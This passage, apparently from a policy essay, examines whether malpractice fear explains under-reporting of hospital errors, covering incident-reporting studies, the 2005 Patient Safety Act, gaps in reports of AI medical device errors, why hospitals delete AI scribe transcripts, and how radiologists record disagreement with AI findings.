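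Capturing an event often made little difference. HHS OIG had enough information about 48 of the 94 captured events to say what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events externally, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15.

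### Fear, time and recognition

The hospital administrators who answered HHS OIG in the first study mostly blamed staff's failure to recognize events as reportable. They thought this explained 62% of all the events, for instance because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had missed this time. The administrators suspected people had been too busy or had assumed someone else would file the report. Even if fear of lawsuits explained all of the second group, it would account for only about three in ten of the missing reports.

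Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and a fall can lead to a lawsuit at least as easily as a catheter infection can, so training explains the difference better than fear of lawsuits does. The later study also found that staff often failed to recognize harm. They had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and TechTarget reports that in another 20% they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness.

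But administrators were explaining to a federal inspector why other people had not reported. They might not have known that a nurse was afraid, or might not have wanted to say so. HHS OIG also acknowledged that some hospitals might have withheld reports because of potential liability, in which case the true capture rate in 2008 was higher than 14%.

Surveys of staff find much more fear, though the results vary widely.

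| Respondents | Fear | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 211 cancer-care staff | 59.2% worried about legal action; 49.3% worried about discipline | 33.6% said the form took too long |
| About 5,800 Japanese resident doctors | 6.3% felt they would be punished | 45.1% said reporting took time |
| 232 nurses who had not reported their own exposure to blood or body fluids | 44.8% strongly feared blame | 37.9% strongly agreed that the process was too long or complicated |

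The first row comes from *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, which asked people whether they agreed with a series of statements. People can easily agree that they worry about legal action even if the worry has never stopped them from filing a report. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* did not ask about lawsuits. It found that 39% of residents who had never filed a report did not know the criteria, compared with 25% of those who had. Residents who had filed a report complained more about the time it took.

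The nurses in the third row answered differently depending on the question. In *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, fear of blame was among the reasons for not reporting that they endorsed most strongly. But when they had to name the most important reason, slightly more chose the long process (13.8%) than fear of blame (12.5%). These nurses had been exposed themselves, so no injured patient could sue. Much of the fear that staff describe would therefore probably remain if malpractice suits disappeared.

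*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting across 110 articles. Fear of bad consequences was the largest category, with 161 mentions, but only 30 of those concerned litigation. These counts don't measure how many reports each barrier prevents, but they suggest that lawsuits are one fear among several, alongside blame, judgement by colleagues and damage to a career.

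Staff also lose interest when reporting seems to achieve nothing. A midwife interviewed for *Beyond the report* had often written recommendations on the form and could not recall ever getting a response. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups at an English mental health and community trust, where staff named time as the biggest barrier. Many also thought the main purpose of the reports was to work out whom to blame. If they were right, a law that kept the reports from patients' lawyers would not have reassured them much.

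### What the 2005 Act protects

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly to ease hospitals' worries about liability. The Act created patient safety organizations, outside bodies that analyse reports from hospitals that choose to work with them. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), the Act protects data and analysis that a hospital prepares for such an organization and reports to it, if the material could help improve care. With limited exceptions, plaintiffs cannot use a subpoena or discovery to obtain this material, which the statute calls patient safety work product. Unlike the protection for lawyers' work product, this protection does not require that anyone expected a lawsuit.

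The medical record, billing and discharge information, and other original records remain discoverable. In the sepsis example, these would include the chart and probably the alert software's log. The nurse's account of why the alert seemed wrong might be protected if the hospital had collected it for its patient safety organization. The distinction between original records and protected reports also complicates proposals to shield AI scribe transcripts, because a transcript is the source for the chart.

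The Act also forbids employers from punishing staff for making a report in good faith. Employers can still discipline staff for the mistake itself, whereas aviation's protected reporting can spare a pilot the penalty for some mistakes.

Courts disagree about whether the Act protects incident reports that state law already requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold information that normally belongs in a state-required incident report. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), partly because the state's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse incidents. But in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appellate court protected incident reports that a hospital had prepared for and submitted to its patient safety organization.

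A nurse deciding how frankly to write a report therefore cannot be sure who will read it. Hospitals share this uncertainty. In interviews with HHS OIG, some hospitals, safety organizations and outside experts thought the legal protection had encouraged hospitals to take part. Others described hospitals that stayed away because they feared a court would not uphold it. Some hospitals also reported that state inspectors had asked for protected material.

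Experts at one patient advocacy organization had the opposite concern. They suspected that some hospitals reported events to a patient safety organization only to keep the information from patients and families. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. If it does, the Act may produce frank records but leave injured patients with less information than they would have had before it.

### Whether protection led to more reports

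There is little evidence that protecting incident reports from lawsuits led hospital staff to write more of them. More than half of acute-care hospitals were working with a patient safety organization by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable. But a hospital can join one without its nurses writing more reports.

The national database that the Act established has attracted few contributions. HHS OIG found that only three patient safety organizations sent it data in 2022. The database received about 200,000 reports that year, while one organization said that it collected 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that the government would use the data to punish them. Cost was also an obstacle, as was the database's standard federal format, which about half of the organizations working with hospitals used. Experts told HHS OIG that the database's analyses were too general to be very useful.

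HHS OIG's two studies of harm are also a poor before-and-after test. The first covers October 2008, around the time the organizations were starting up, and the second covers October 2018. The studies count captured events differently, and they have no comparison group because the Act applied nationwide and hospitals chose whether to take part. The state court rulings might offer a better test. If reports had fallen in Kentucky after 2014 but not in neighbouring states, that would suggest that staff, or at least their managers, had relied on the protection.

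Two university hospital systems tried to reduce the risk of lawsuits without changing the law. The University of Michigan's system, whose falling claims Schwartz described, began its disclosure and compensation programme in 2001. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that the average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. The rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and total liability costs fell by 59%. Claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan in the later years of the study. The health system employed its own doctors and had its own insurance company, so it could offer settlements more easily than a hospital whose doctors each had their own insurer.

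Those results concern claims, but evidence from the University of Illinois at Chicago also covers reporting. In 2006 its hospital introduced a programme called the Seven Pillars, which combined incident reporting with investigation, disclosure, apology, waived bills and staff training. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert et al., 2016) compared the hospital's data from before and after the change, covering 2002 to 2014. The number of incident reports nearly doubled, the number of claims halved, and legal fees and settlement amounts fell.

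This is good evidence that a hospital can get far more reports from its staff while patients keep the right to sue. It is much weaker evidence about whether legal protection affects reporting. The hospital encouraged and trained staff to report at the same time as it changed how it responded to injured patients, and the study had no comparison hospital. The programme may also have lowered the practical legal risk, because a case that settles early never reaches discovery. Staff might have reported more because of that lower risk, or because someone explained what to report and then acted on the reports.

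### AI errors in hospital reports

Pennsylvania is a good place to look for AI errors because it requires hospitals to report events whether or not they caused harm. In Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs data science at the Patient Safety Authority, says about 96% of the reports describe events without serious harm. The state received more than 300,000 reports in 2024.

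In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, written for the Patient Safety Authority, Taylor (2025) searched the database for events involving AI. In most reports in the sample, AI had helped to detect or prevent a problem, for instance by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. Very few reports described AI as a cause. In those, AI had misread an image, or a new monitoring program had produced so many notifications that staff were slow to see an urgent one.

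Taylor warns that the true number may be higher, because a search cannot find a report that mentions neither AI nor the product's name. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, and a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may not discover the error until much later. Jones adds that when a clinician rejects a poor recommendation, staff may see that as a normal part of working with the software rather than as an incident.

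None of these explanations involves liability. Administrators gave HHS OIG similar explanations for other kinds of harm, where the main difficulty was recognizing that there was something to report. This is even harder with AI, since the nurse who dismissed the sepsis alert would have to know that the software was wrong, or even that it was AI. Neither Taylor nor Jones tested whether staff were also afraid, so fear may account for some of the missing reports.

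The Patient Safety Authority now asks hospitals to write "AI" in the description and to name the software. That would make the reports easier to find, but would not help when nobody realizes that AI was involved.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a separate national database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but individual doctors and nurses report voluntarily.

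*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. These reports lacked basic facts more often than reports about devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
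| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location matters because performance can vary between hospitals, as it does with the Epic Sepsis Model. But AI may not explain all of the extra gaps. Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, and one was a blood glucose monitor that people use at home with a phone app. Home users are less likely than a hospital to supply complete information. In some cases the manufacturer tried to follow up and the user did not reply.

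The database is also poorly suited to recording errors that are not malfunctions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong about the group, but no single prediction can be called a malfunction, since an 80% chance allows for a healthy patient. A doctor who sees a few of these patients has no obvious event to report. Babic and colleagues point out that this kind of failure appears only when someone compares many predictions with the patients' outcomes.

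Even a detailed report may obscure the cause. One patient received a false negative result from software that analyses blood flow in the heart, and later needed urgent treatment. The database recorded an injury, but the company investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst. In many reports of glucose monitor malfunctions, the company similarly concluded that the user had made a mistake, such as using an expired cartridge. These conclusions may be correct, but the manufacturer has an interest in reaching them, and a report that ends with user error doesn't show whether a better design would have prevented the mistake.

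A more recent study suggests that the database misses serious problems altogether. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for reports about 903 AI devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. It found none for 826 of them, yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all 43 recalled devices. The search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some reports, and a company can recall a device for a fault found in its own testing. Still, a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

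Poor form design and missing knowledge explain most of these gaps better than liability does. A blank date gives a company little protection in court. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* had to screen reports by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI. Federal law also generally bars private litigants from using a hospital's mandatory device reports as evidence, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. If fear of those reports being used in court were the main obstacle, we would expect hospitals to report AI errors fairly freely.

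Liability could still affect whether anyone files a report and how a manufacturer describes the cause. Babic and colleagues expected uncertainty about responsibility to discourage reporting, but in the heart software case the company reported an error that was not a malfunction of its device. One case cannot show whether they were right in general, and the database does not include the reports that companies decided not to file.

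Better forms would help with the visible part of the problem. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports about AI include much the same diagnostic details as the sepsis log, along with the uncertainty of the output and what the user did in response. The reports would also include the number of times people used the system, where that can be defined. Without that number, a reader who sees ten reports about one product and two about another can tell almost nothing about which is safer. A nurse could not supply most of this from memory at the end of a shift, so the hospital's software would have to attach it to the report automatically.

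## Why hospitals delete AI scribe transcripts

AI scribes create the detailed source material that incident reports often lack. The software records a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Yet most hospitals seem to let the recording and transcript be deleted within weeks or months. Fear of malpractice suits is probably one reason, but privacy and product design could also explain much of it.

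### From the conversation to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an AI scribe turns speech into a note. A microphone captures the voices in the room as digital audio, which some products store as a recording and others process in real time. Speech recognition software then produces a transcript, choosing plausible words where the speech is unclear, and tries to label each speaker. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note in the required format. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can carry through to the draft note.

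| Record | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The scribe company; many hospitals never receive it | Weeks or months |
| Transcript | The scribe company, sometimes with access for the doctor | Weeks or months |
| Draft note | The doctor, for review | Until the doctor edits and signs it |
| Doctor's edits | The hospital | Merged into the signed note |
| Signed note | The hospital | The normal period for medical records |

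Retention periods vary because no common standard governs them. The legal scholars Gerke and Simon compared vendors' practices in a 2026 article in NEJM AI. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the first to document how widely companies differ in handling audio, transcripts and notes. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, according to its chief AI officer. Microsoft says its scribe, Dragon Copilot, stores them for up to 90 days. Midwest Medical Edition's *Virtual Scribing* mentions a large vendor that kept recordings for a year, but adds that periods were getting shorter.

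In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that the scribe company Nabla erased its recordings for what it called data safety reasons. Without the recordings, nobody could check a transcript against what people had said. The report is now two years old and describes only one company, so it may not reflect current practice across the industry.

### Fear of malpractice suits

The best-known account of why hospitals delete transcripts is *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?*, which Goodman and Morgan published in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 2025. According to *AI Medical Scribes*, a patient group's summary of the article, Goodman and Morgan believe that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. They say hospitals do this mainly because a transcript could become evidence in a malpractice suit. Hospitals keep the transcript while the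 doctor edits the note, then delete it before a lawyer would have time to file a claim. A risk-management committee led by the hospital's lawyers usually makes the decision, and the lawyers see the dangers of keeping transcripts more clearly than the benefits.

Hospitals don't publish their retention policies, so Goodman and Morgan relied on conversations with colleagues and discussions in national research and legal networks, not on a survey. The people they spoke to probably know whether their own hospital deletes transcripts, but may not know why. The claim that "most or perhaps all" hospitals delete them is a guess about thousands of institutions, though it fits what UCLA and Microsoft have said.

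Malpractice insurers provide more direct evidence of the motive. In *Always On*, written for the insurer ProAssurance, Byrne (2025) sees "scant justification for retaining these audio logs" once an accurate note is in the record. Byrne warns that a full recording would "undoubtedly be discoverable", and that even a minor inconsistency between it and the note could undermine the whole record and suggest that the doctor had not reviewed the draft properly. Byrne recommends a clear, consistently followed deletion policy, partly to avoid accusations of spoliation (improperly destroying evidence).

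This is explicit advice to delete recordings because of lawsuits, but it does not show how many hospitals follow it. Byrne also assumes the note is accurate, and the recording would help someone check that.

Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* warns that a legal hold can override such a policy. But if the hospital deletes everything after 14 days, a hold will save the recording only if someone expects a lawsuit within that time. A missed diagnosis can take far longer to discover.

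The danger is still largely hypothetical. Healthcare Dive reports no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, although a doctor and lawyer it interviewed cautioned that some may be moving slowly through the courts. Hospitals are therefore acting on what their lawyers expect rather than on verdicts. Anaesthetists once had similar fears about automatic charts, with little evidence from lawsuits to support them.

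Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes an early court case. Gail Raphael, a patient in Washington State, asked for the recording of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. A trial judge ruled that the clinic used the recording for an "administrative purpose", so the state's medical records law did not entitle her to a copy. The American Medical Association, which supported the clinic, also wants such recordings protected from discovery. The judge did not decide this main legal question, so a patient who sues for malpractice could still demand a recording that exists.

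The association and its allies also argued that a recording does not contain the doctor's professional judgement, which appears only in the final note. This claim seems too strong. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), family doctors near Toronto said that using the scribe led them to explain their reasoning aloud, so that the software would capture it and the patient would understand it. For those doctors, the recording may contain more of their reasoning than the note does.

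### Tracing one wrong line

Suppose a doctor decides to stop a patient's tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. Three months later, a pharmacist reads in the signed note that the patient should continue it.

The mistake could have arisen in at least four ways.

| Source of the error | Audio | Transcript | Draft | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
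| Summarizing | Stop | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Doctor's edit | Stop | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| Doctor misspoke | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |

A hospital that has only the signed note cannot tell how an error got into it. If it also has the AI's draft, it can tell whether the doctor introduced the error while editing. With the transcript as well, it can identify a summarizing error. But it needs the audio to learn whether the software misheard the doctor or the doctor misspoke.

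Each of these errors needs a different remedy. A better microphone might help with the first, and a different language model with the second. A confusing screen or a rushed doctor might explain an edit that introduces an error. If the doctor named the wrong drug, replacing the scribe would not prevent the error.

Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the note prompts anyone to look for them. Goodman and Morgan give a hypothetical example of a patient whose back pain feels like fire across one side. The area hurts to touch, ibuprofen does not help, and movement does not make the pain worse. The scribe records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The omitted details might have suggested shingles without a rash, but the next doctor to read the note would see only ordinary back pain.

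Mislabelled speakers cause subtler errors. If the software attributes a doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note may list chest pain as a symptom. In the same way, the note can record a family member's illness as the patient's. Kuhn warns that such notes can read naturally even when the meaning has changed.

If a hospital kept only the audio, an investigator could not reliably recreate the draft that the doctor saw. Healthcare Dive explains that a scribe that processes the same visit twice will produce two different notes. The hospital would therefore need to keep the draft itself and, ideally, the version of the model that wrote it.

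ConsultantLive's *AI Scribes Help Reduce Burnout, With Lee Schwamm, MD* describes tools that link each phrase in a draft to the transcript or audio behind it. Doctors can use these links to check the draft before signing, but the links stop working once the company deletes the source.

After deletion, the doctor's memory may be the only check left. Gerke and Simon (2025) warn in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that doctors who rely on memory may be unable to find errors if nobody validated the transcript before the recording was destroyed. All 17 doctors in the Toronto study described the burden of correcting transcription errors. Scribes may also weaken doctors' memory, since five of the 17 said they recalled less about their patients. The group was small and most had used a scribe for less than six months, but the effect is plausible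 because they no longer took their own notes.

The doctor is responsible for any error in the signed note, whatever its source. Without the earlier versions, the note shows who accepted the text but not whether the software or the doctor made the error. A doctor who overlooks one bad line in a long draft could take the blame for a company's faulty speech recognition, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

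The law is stricter about changes made after the doctor signs. *Using AI medical scribes*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, cites a state rule that a correction to the medical record must identify its author and date and leave the original text legible. TMLT applies this rule to errors that doctors find after signing. A correction made before signing may leave no such record.

### How researchers count the errors

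Kuhn cites one study in which 70% of AI scribe drafts contained at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3% of key clinical elements. In a simulated test of five products, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

Researchers can't count what a note omits without knowing what people said, so they often use staged or prerecorded visits. In *Physicians Beat AI Scribes* (2026), AI scribes from 11 companies each wrote notes from five recorded scenarios. Clinicians then rated these notes alongside others written by 18 human clinicians, without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness, though the researchers called the differences modest.

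*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products in a similar way, using recordings of a doctor with a standardized patient, a person trained to play a patient. The recordings are publicly available, so other researchers can rerun the test when the products change. They couldn't do this with a real visit whose audio a company had deleted.

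But a hospital cannot learn from a handful of staged visits how well the scribe works for its own patients. Real patients interrupt, mumble, bring relatives and point to where it hurts. Kuhn cites research on home healthcare in which speech recognition was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients.

These tests also measure errors in drafts, while patients are affected by the notes doctors sign. Suppose that 70 of every 100 drafts contain exactly one error. If doctors catch nine errors in ten, seven signed notes will be wrong, but if they catch only half, 35 will be. According to the patient group's summary, Goodman and Morgan found a lack of peer-reviewed studies of real visits that measured how often scribes make errors and how often doctors catch them. Such a study would have to compare the transcript, and preferably the audio, with the draft and the signed note. Hospitals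 that delete recordings, transcripts and drafts cannot do this for past visits.

### Privacy, cost and vendor control

Hospitals have good reasons unrelated to malpractice for deleting recordings. Patients talk to doctors about drug use, sex and their relatives' illnesses, and a recording captures all of it in the patient's own voice. Gerke and Simon describe a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, but who reluctantly agrees to be recorded and then never asks. The patient might have asked if the hospital had promised to delete the audio quickly.

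Deletion also leaves less for hackers to steal. But the law professor Sharona Hoffman told the New York Times that information from scribes is not necessarily more exposed than other medical data, which hospitals keep for years. Security is a reason to limit copies of any sensitive record, so it does not explain why hospitals would treat transcripts so differently from charts.

Privacy law brings its own risk of lawsuits. *AI Scribes Pose Liability Risks*, from MICA, another malpractice insurer, describes a pending suit against Heartland Dental, a company that provides business services to dentists. Patients allege that its phone vendor used AI to listen to and analyse their calls without their consent. Gerke and Simon cite a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to recordings for medical purposes. The chiropractor used the recordings to teach others how to sell long courses of treatment,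 and was convicted under the federal wiretapping law.

Both cases depend on consent and on how the recordings were used. Deleting a recording after two weeks would leave less time to misuse it, but would not make up for a failure to ask permission. Midwest Medical Edition also reports that no specific regulation sets how long a vendor keeps a recording. American hospitals therefore seem to have considerable freedom to choose a retention period, provided they handle the data lawfully.

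The vendors' copies are some evidence that hospitals don't delete transcripts only to protect privacy. According to Goodman and Morgan, some AI companies keep de-identified transcripts and audio, with names and other identifying details removed, and use them to build future products. If privacy were a hospital's only concern, it could keep de-identified transcripts too, or stop the vendor from keeping them. Lawyers' fears explain this pattern better. But a hospital may have signed the vendor's standard contract without comparing the vendor's retention policy with its own.

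The design of commercial scribes also matters. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* explains that commercial products often process data on the vendor's own systems, which limits a hospital's ability to reuse the data for research or to improve care. Berta was developed partly in response to this problem. If the hospital never receives the audio and the vendor deletes it by default, keeping it would take a special effort, and it may be lost without anyone deciding to destroy evidence.

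Storage is too cheap to explain the deletion of transcripts. One health system used scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 20 minutes and produced 3,000 words, at about six bytes a word, the transcripts would take up

2,500,000 × 3,000 × 6 bytes = 45 billion bytes,

or 45 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Audio takes up much more space, and a hospital would have to pay to keep either kind of record secure. Foley & Lardner also point to the cost of reviewing retained material in an audit or lawsuit. That could be a large expense, since lawyers may have to read or listen to it. It is a cost of litigation that would exist even if every recording showed excellent care.

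### When a transcript helps the doctor

MICA acknowledges that there are conversations "you would rather not have a record of" if a lawsuit follows. But it also advises practices to find out whether they could retrieve recordings to defend themselves against lawsuits or complaints, and whether the retention period matches the statute of limitations, the deadline for suing, which is usually measured in years. Two insurers concerned about malpractice have thus pointed their clients towards very different retention periods.

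For instance, a doctor might warn a patient about a drug's side effects and then fail to notice that the scribe left the warning out of the note. If the patient later suffers that side effect and does not remember the conversation, the transcript may be the doctor's best defence. Misrai and colleagues similarly argue that a transcript can help defend a doctor if it shows reasoning in line with medical guidelines. They add that a transcript's value in a dispute depends on its accuracy and context.

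Patients can also make their own recordings, which is already common in cancer care. If a patient's recording is edited or incomplete, a hospital that has deleted its copy might have nothing to compare it with. Goodman and Morgan hope this will persuade some hospital lawyers to reconsider.

However, even careful doctors have reason to fear a transcript. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, point out that clinical notes have always been selective. Any transcript will therefore contain remarks that the doctor reasonably left out of the note. If the patient with back pain turns out to have shingles, the words "like fire" will look like an obvious clue in hindsight, as fetal heart traces often do. Byrne is right that a small discrepancy could be made to look serious.

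A hospital must choose how long to keep transcripts before it knows which ones will help. Deletion protects a doctor who missed something but harms one who gave a warning that the note omitted. A committee of lawyers may reasonably expect the first kind of case to cost more, but it has little evidence either way because there are no public cases to learn from.

### Ways to keep more of the evidence

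Misrai and colleagues propose keeping the audio, with restricted access, either until the doctor has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period in which the hospital can check a sample. The company would then permanently delete the audio, and the hospital would keep a pseudonymized transcript, with a code in place of the patient's name. UCLA's 14 days would already be long enough to check a sample if staff had time.

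Sampling would work well for common errors but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose that one note in 500 contains a dangerous mistake about a drug. A random sample of 200 visits would have a 33% chance of including at least one such note. The hospital would need to check about 1,500 visits to raise that chance to 95%. Misrai and colleagues suggest combining random samples, weighted towards riskier visits, with automatic reviews of certain serious situations. But many injuries come to light only after the audio has been deleted, when a review can no longer use it.

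Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts so that nobody can link them to a particular patient or doctor. That would remove much of the legal risk, but it would also prevent researchers from answering some of the questions that make transcripts valuable, such as whether patients with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before their diagnosis. Gerke and Simon add that other datasets can make it fairly easy to re-identify people, and that voices may need to be specially altered.

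De-identified records could still show where scribes go wrong. A hospital could store each transcript with its draft and signed note, remove the identifying details from all three, and break the link to the patient. Researchers could then count summarizing errors and see how many the doctors corrected, but they could not use these records to explain what happened to a particular injured patient.

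Another proposal is to protect transcripts that hospitals use only for quality improvement. The law already protects material used for that purpose in some circumstances. But because the transcript is a source for the chart, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 might protect an auditor's analysis of the transcript and not the transcript itself.

For transcripts that remain linked to patients, Goodman and Morgan therefore suggest new laws. A safe harbour could protect hospitals that keep transcripts, or a malpractice "blackout" period could shield the transcripts from discovery for a time. One objection is that an injured patient would lose access to what may be the best evidence of what happened. This objection is much stronger if the hospital would have kept the transcript without a shield. If the hospital would otherwise have deleted it after two weeks, the patient would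 not have had it anyway, and other patients would gain from what the hospital learned. Lawmakers cannot tell which situation is more common until someone surveys hospitals, which Goodman and Morgan suggest doing anonymously.

Protection from lawsuits would not remove the fear of discipline, which also discourages staff from filing incident reports. Misrai and colleagues want an independent committee to conduct audits and keep its findings separate from any disciplinary process. Doctors could contest a finding, and auditors would apply only the guidelines in force on the day of the visit. Auditors could also record that they had too little information to judge, since doctors don't say everything they are thinking. Misrai and colleagues present this as a policy argument, and their only supporting trial is a small pilot that has not tested the full system.

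Longer retention could also change the conversation. Misrai and colleagues worry that doctors who expect an audit will start reciting their reasoning for the auditor. Byrne already advises practices to train staff on what the scribe captures and "how to communicate accordingly". A doctor who follows that advice might explain things more clearly to the patient, or might avoid thinking aloud about an uncertain diagnosis. In the second case, the transcript would be a complete and accurate record of a less candid conversation, and comparing it with the audio would not show that the doctor had held anything back.

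## What radiologists record when they disagree with AI

When a doctor corrects an AI scribe's draft, the signed note usually doesn't show the correction. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, can also overrule AI without leaving a record. Suppose an AI tool flags a possible brain bleed on a CT scan, and the radiologist checks the area and decides it is normal. The practice can store the flag with the images, or discard it and keep only the radiologist's report. The radiologist can also mention the flag in the report and explain why it seemed wrong.

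Storing the AI's flag makes little difference to the patient if the radiologist was right to dismiss it. But if there was a bleed, a jury can see from the stored flag that the software found it while there was still time to act.

### Conflicting advice about storage

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college's council approved in 2026, recommends against permanently storing AI output unless a doctor has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. It leaves each practice to consider whether radiologists should report the output and any disagreement with it, but notes that some states may require them to report the output.

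This advice makes medical sense, since an unreviewed flag in a patient's file could mislead the next doctor. The college also suggests that practices monitor how often radiologists override the AI. A practice could follow both pieces of advice by keeping a monitoring log outside the patient's file, but plaintiffs might still obtain that log unless it qualified for the legal protection that covers some safety reviews.

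A group at Emory University agreed on how to handle many unexpected AI findings, but not on whether to store the ones that radiologists reject or show them to patients (ACR Bulletin, 2023). According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images.

British radiology departments may move towards storing AI findings. Under a 2026 consultation draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the software would send its findings to the image archive and the reporting system before a radiologist started reading. Any finding the radiologist disagreed with would therefore already be on file.

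In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, written for the insurer The Doctors Company, Song reports advice from the malpractice defence attorney Terrence Schafer. He recommends that radiologists who reject an AI finding record that they looked at the area and why they disagreed. This is meant to answer an accusation that the radiologist ignored an available safeguard, but specific reasons would also help someone trying to understand any error.

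Virtual Radiologic (vRad), a large American practice, avoids part of the problem by running the AI after the radiologist has signed the report. According to Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, software then compares the report with the AI's output. If they differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and sends the case back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. The practice chose five conditions for this programme, including brain bleeds, after analysing which missed diagnoses cost the most in malpractice cases. That choice supports the view that lawsuits can lead organizations to check their work more carefully. For each disputed scan, vRad produces a first opinion, an AI result and a second opinion, which would make a very useful record if the practice kept all of them.

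### The marks that mammographers threw away

Radiologists had this argument long before current AI. From the early 2000s, many used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check again. An engineer at the CAD company R2 Technology told the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2005) that he believed radiologists had discarded more than 8 million sets of results.

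Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who often wrote about malpractice, thought radiologists were entitled to discard the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) once they had signed the report. He expected a jury to assume that the radiologist had made a mistake if CAD had marked the place where a cancer later developed. Matthew Freedman, who had testified as an expert witness, advised keeping the marks because a missing result could look as if the radiologist was hiding something, and a saved one might show that CAD had marked a different part of the breast.

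The healthcare lawyer Thomas Greeson pointed out that computer-aided detection (CAD) did not always mark the same spots when it processed the same film twice. A radiologist who kept one printout might be unable to prove years later that the crucial mark on it had been a fluke. But this inconsistency is also a reason to keep the marks, because without a record nobody could reliably recreate what the radiologist had seen.

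Discarding the marks did not keep CAD out of court either. In an Ohio case, *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, a defence expert ran a mammogram through CAD at the time of the trial, and the software did not mark the cancer that the radiologists had allegedly missed. The jury found for the defendants, though it is unknown how much the CAD result influenced them. An appeals court accepted this evidence in 2004. A plaintiff's expert could try to introduce a result from newer software that does find the cancer, although Berlin doubted that a judge would allow it.

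The best evidence of how radiologists handled CAD marks and what they feared is a small survey. *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography* (Mezrich and Siegel, 2013) reports 45 responses to an online questionnaire. About 71% of respondents rarely or never archived CAD results, and 82% worried that archived marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. At least 24 of the 45 therefore had this worry and rarely or never archived the results.

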